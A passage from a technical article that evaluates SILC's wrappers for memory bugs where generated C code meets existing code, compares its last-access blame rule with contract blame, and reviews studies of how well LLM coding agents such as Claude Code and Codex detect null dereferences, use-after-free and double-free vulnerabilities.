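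| Project | Lines of code | Manifest bugs | Blocked | Time per function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPAC | 690,000 | 105 | 89 | About 12 minutes |
| OpenSSL | 465,000 | 64 | 51 | 6.6 minutes |
| NanoNNG | 268,000 | 21 | 21 | About 2.5 minutes |
| openNDS | 6,300 | 20 | 20 | 5 seconds |
| libming | 53,600 | 18 | 18 | 4.8 minutes |
| freeglut | 27,000 | 16 | 16 | 1 minute |
| Lotos, Tcpreplay, matio and cblosc2 | 20,000–98,000 | 13 | 13 | 2 seconds to 1 minute |
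| Total | | 257 | 228 (89%) | |

The count of one bug for cblosc2 is an inference. Its row in the paper lists no bugs but gives SILC's block rate as 100%, and the column total is one higher than the sum of the other rows.

All 29 misses were in GPAC and OpenSSL. Pulse reported none of these bugs, and the researchers found them by reading the code. SILC blocked every bug that Pulse could prove, so the 89% mostly measures Pulse's ability to find bugs. The true share could be lower if the researchers also overlooked bugs.

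The numbers also contain a lot of repetition. For example, the 20 bugs in openNDS are two bugs in each of ten versions of the same function. The researchers report no tests of whether the programs still worked properly with the wrappers in place.

Analysing the project takes nearly all the running time. In GPAC, tracking responsibility took just over one of the 12 minutes, and generating a wrapper took about a second. Tracking took a much larger share of the time in some smaller projects, such as freeglut, where it took 37 of 60 seconds.

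### Where the last-access rule goes wrong

The last side to access a resource need not be the one at fault. Suppose an existing program destroys its items with `free(it)` and has always leaked their labels. A programmer then adds a generated function that prints the label just before this happens:

```c
void print_label(struct item *it) {
    puts(it->label);
}
```

The leak has existed since the program was written, but the generated code is now the last code to read the label. Under SILC's published rules, that would make the generated code responsible for the leak, and SILC would wrap `print_label` to free the label after printing. This would stop the leak on that path, but the next programmer would not expect printing an item to destroy its label.

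A wrapper can have side effects even when responsibility is on the sensible side. In the GPAC code printed in the paper, the existing caller discards the returned `GF_BAD_PARAM` and reports success, and the loop continues as if it had handled the frame. The wrapper also rejects zero-byte copies, which the draft of the next C standard allows. Whether skipping an empty frame matters depends on what GPAC does with the packet the function would otherwise have produced.

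The openNDS wrapper assumes that nothing else uses `cpi_query`. If another record held the same pointer, the added `free` would turn a leak into a use-after-free, which is usually worse. If a developer later fixed the leak by making `_client_list_free_node` free the member itself, the wrapper would free it a second time. Lin and colleagues intend wrappers to be temporary, until somebody repairs the code, so the repair has to include removing the wrapper.

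The rule is still useful because it always gives an answer, works without a contract, and narrows a report on a large project to one call. It seems better suited to deciding where to look than to deciding which side was wrong.

### Blame when there is a contract

Some programming languages check contracts while a program runs, and the theory behind these checks has a clearer rule for blame. The caller is to blame if an argument breaks the precondition, and the function is to blame if its result breaks the postcondition. The roles reverse when the argument is a function, because the callee calls it and must meet its precondition.

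Lin and colleagues list three differences between SILC and contract systems. Contract systems mostly serve functional languages, while SILC handles C and its pointers. They detect violations when the program runs, while SILC analyses the source code beforehand. Until recently, contract systems also covered what functions compute but not effects such as freeing memory.

For implicit assumptions, a more important difference is that contract blame requires a contract. If the declaration of `reset_score` requires `u` to be non-null, a crash in the call `reset_score(find_user(7))` is the caller's fault. If it allows `u` to be null, the same crash is the fault of `reset_score`. If it doesn't specify either, neither side has broken an agreement, and the last-access rule assigns blame by convention.

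It is also sometimes better to repair the side that is not at fault. The caller usually has to ensure that conditions on buffer lengths and lifetimes are met, since a function cannot check them. A null check inside the function protects every caller, including future ones, but only if the function can report the problem and its callers check for it. If the existing function has many other callers, changing what it accepts or returns may cause new mismatches, which is a reason to change the generated code first.

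### Asking a model to judge the call

A programmer could skip all this and ask a coding agent whether the call is safe. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* tested this in July 2026 on C and C++ functions, about half of which had a known vulnerability. Two agents, Claude Code and Codex, could search the whole repository, while a third setup gave the model only the function. All three used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They found these shares of the vulnerable functions:

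| Kind of bug | Functions tested | Claude Code | Codex | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null dereference | 138 | 74% | 74% | 72% |
| Use-after-free | 183 | 48% | 32% | 26% |
| Double free | 109 | 21% | 23% | 30% |

The paper concludes that agents systematically lean towards declaring code safe, which is clearly true for use-after-free and double free. Claude Code missed almost four in five double frees, but 92% of its double-free warnings were right. Access to the repository did not obviously help with double frees, although the differences involve only a few functions in a single run.

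The conclusion fits null dereferences less well. Only 59% of the model's warnings were right when it worked alone, and it flagged more functions than were vulnerable. So it under-reported lifetime errors and over-reported null dereferences, which matches the difference in how easily a reader can see these conditions in the code.

One of the missed bugs was a use-after-free in the Linux kernel's Bluetooth code. A function sends a user's message while holding a lock on a socket, and the object behind the socket pointer can become invalid in the meantime. Each setup classified the function as safe all three times it was tested. All of them treated the release of the lock as a sign that the pointer was still valid.

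*Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes simpler mistakes by older Gemini models. One function returns `x[index]` if `index < len`. When told that `len` is the size of the buffer, the agent sometimes called the access safe, overlooking that `x` could be null and `index` could be negative. In other runs it noticed both. Another time, it assumed that the functions `has_value` and `IsEmpty` must be opposites because of "common C++ programming patterns". It kept that assumption even after seeing their definitions, which showed otherwise.

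That assumption is much like the one under which the curl report is wrong, that the missing function does what its name suggests. It held for `Curl_base64_encode` but not for `IsEmpty`. A model that relies on such conventions will usually be right about ordinary code, but a mismatch occurs where one side does not follow the convention the other expects.

Both papers therefore take the final decision away from the model. Sistla and colleagues convert the agent's explanation into logical facts and check whether its conclusion follows from them. This caught six of eight wrong judgements about whether two pieces of code were equivalent. They did not check the facts against the code, so an agent that misread a line could still pass.

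LeanGuard, the tool in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection*, first uses a program to list each dangerous operation in the code and anything that might protect it, such as a null check before a dereference. The model can correct this list but cannot declare an operation safe. A proof checker then marks an operation as open if no listed protection covers it. The last step weighs the open operations against the model's own assessment.

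With Claude Code, this raised the share of double frees found from 21% to 42%, so LeanGuard still misses more than half of them. The share of warnings that were correct fell from 92% to 79%. For use-after-free errors, the share found rose from 48% to 57%. Both agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the experiment provides little evidence of how they would perform with their own companies' best models.

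Models sometimes err toward flagging safe code as unsafe. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Li and Song's NLForge produced far more false alarms than missed violations. Writing down each function's conditions before judging its callers may have helped, but the model and test programs also differed, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much.
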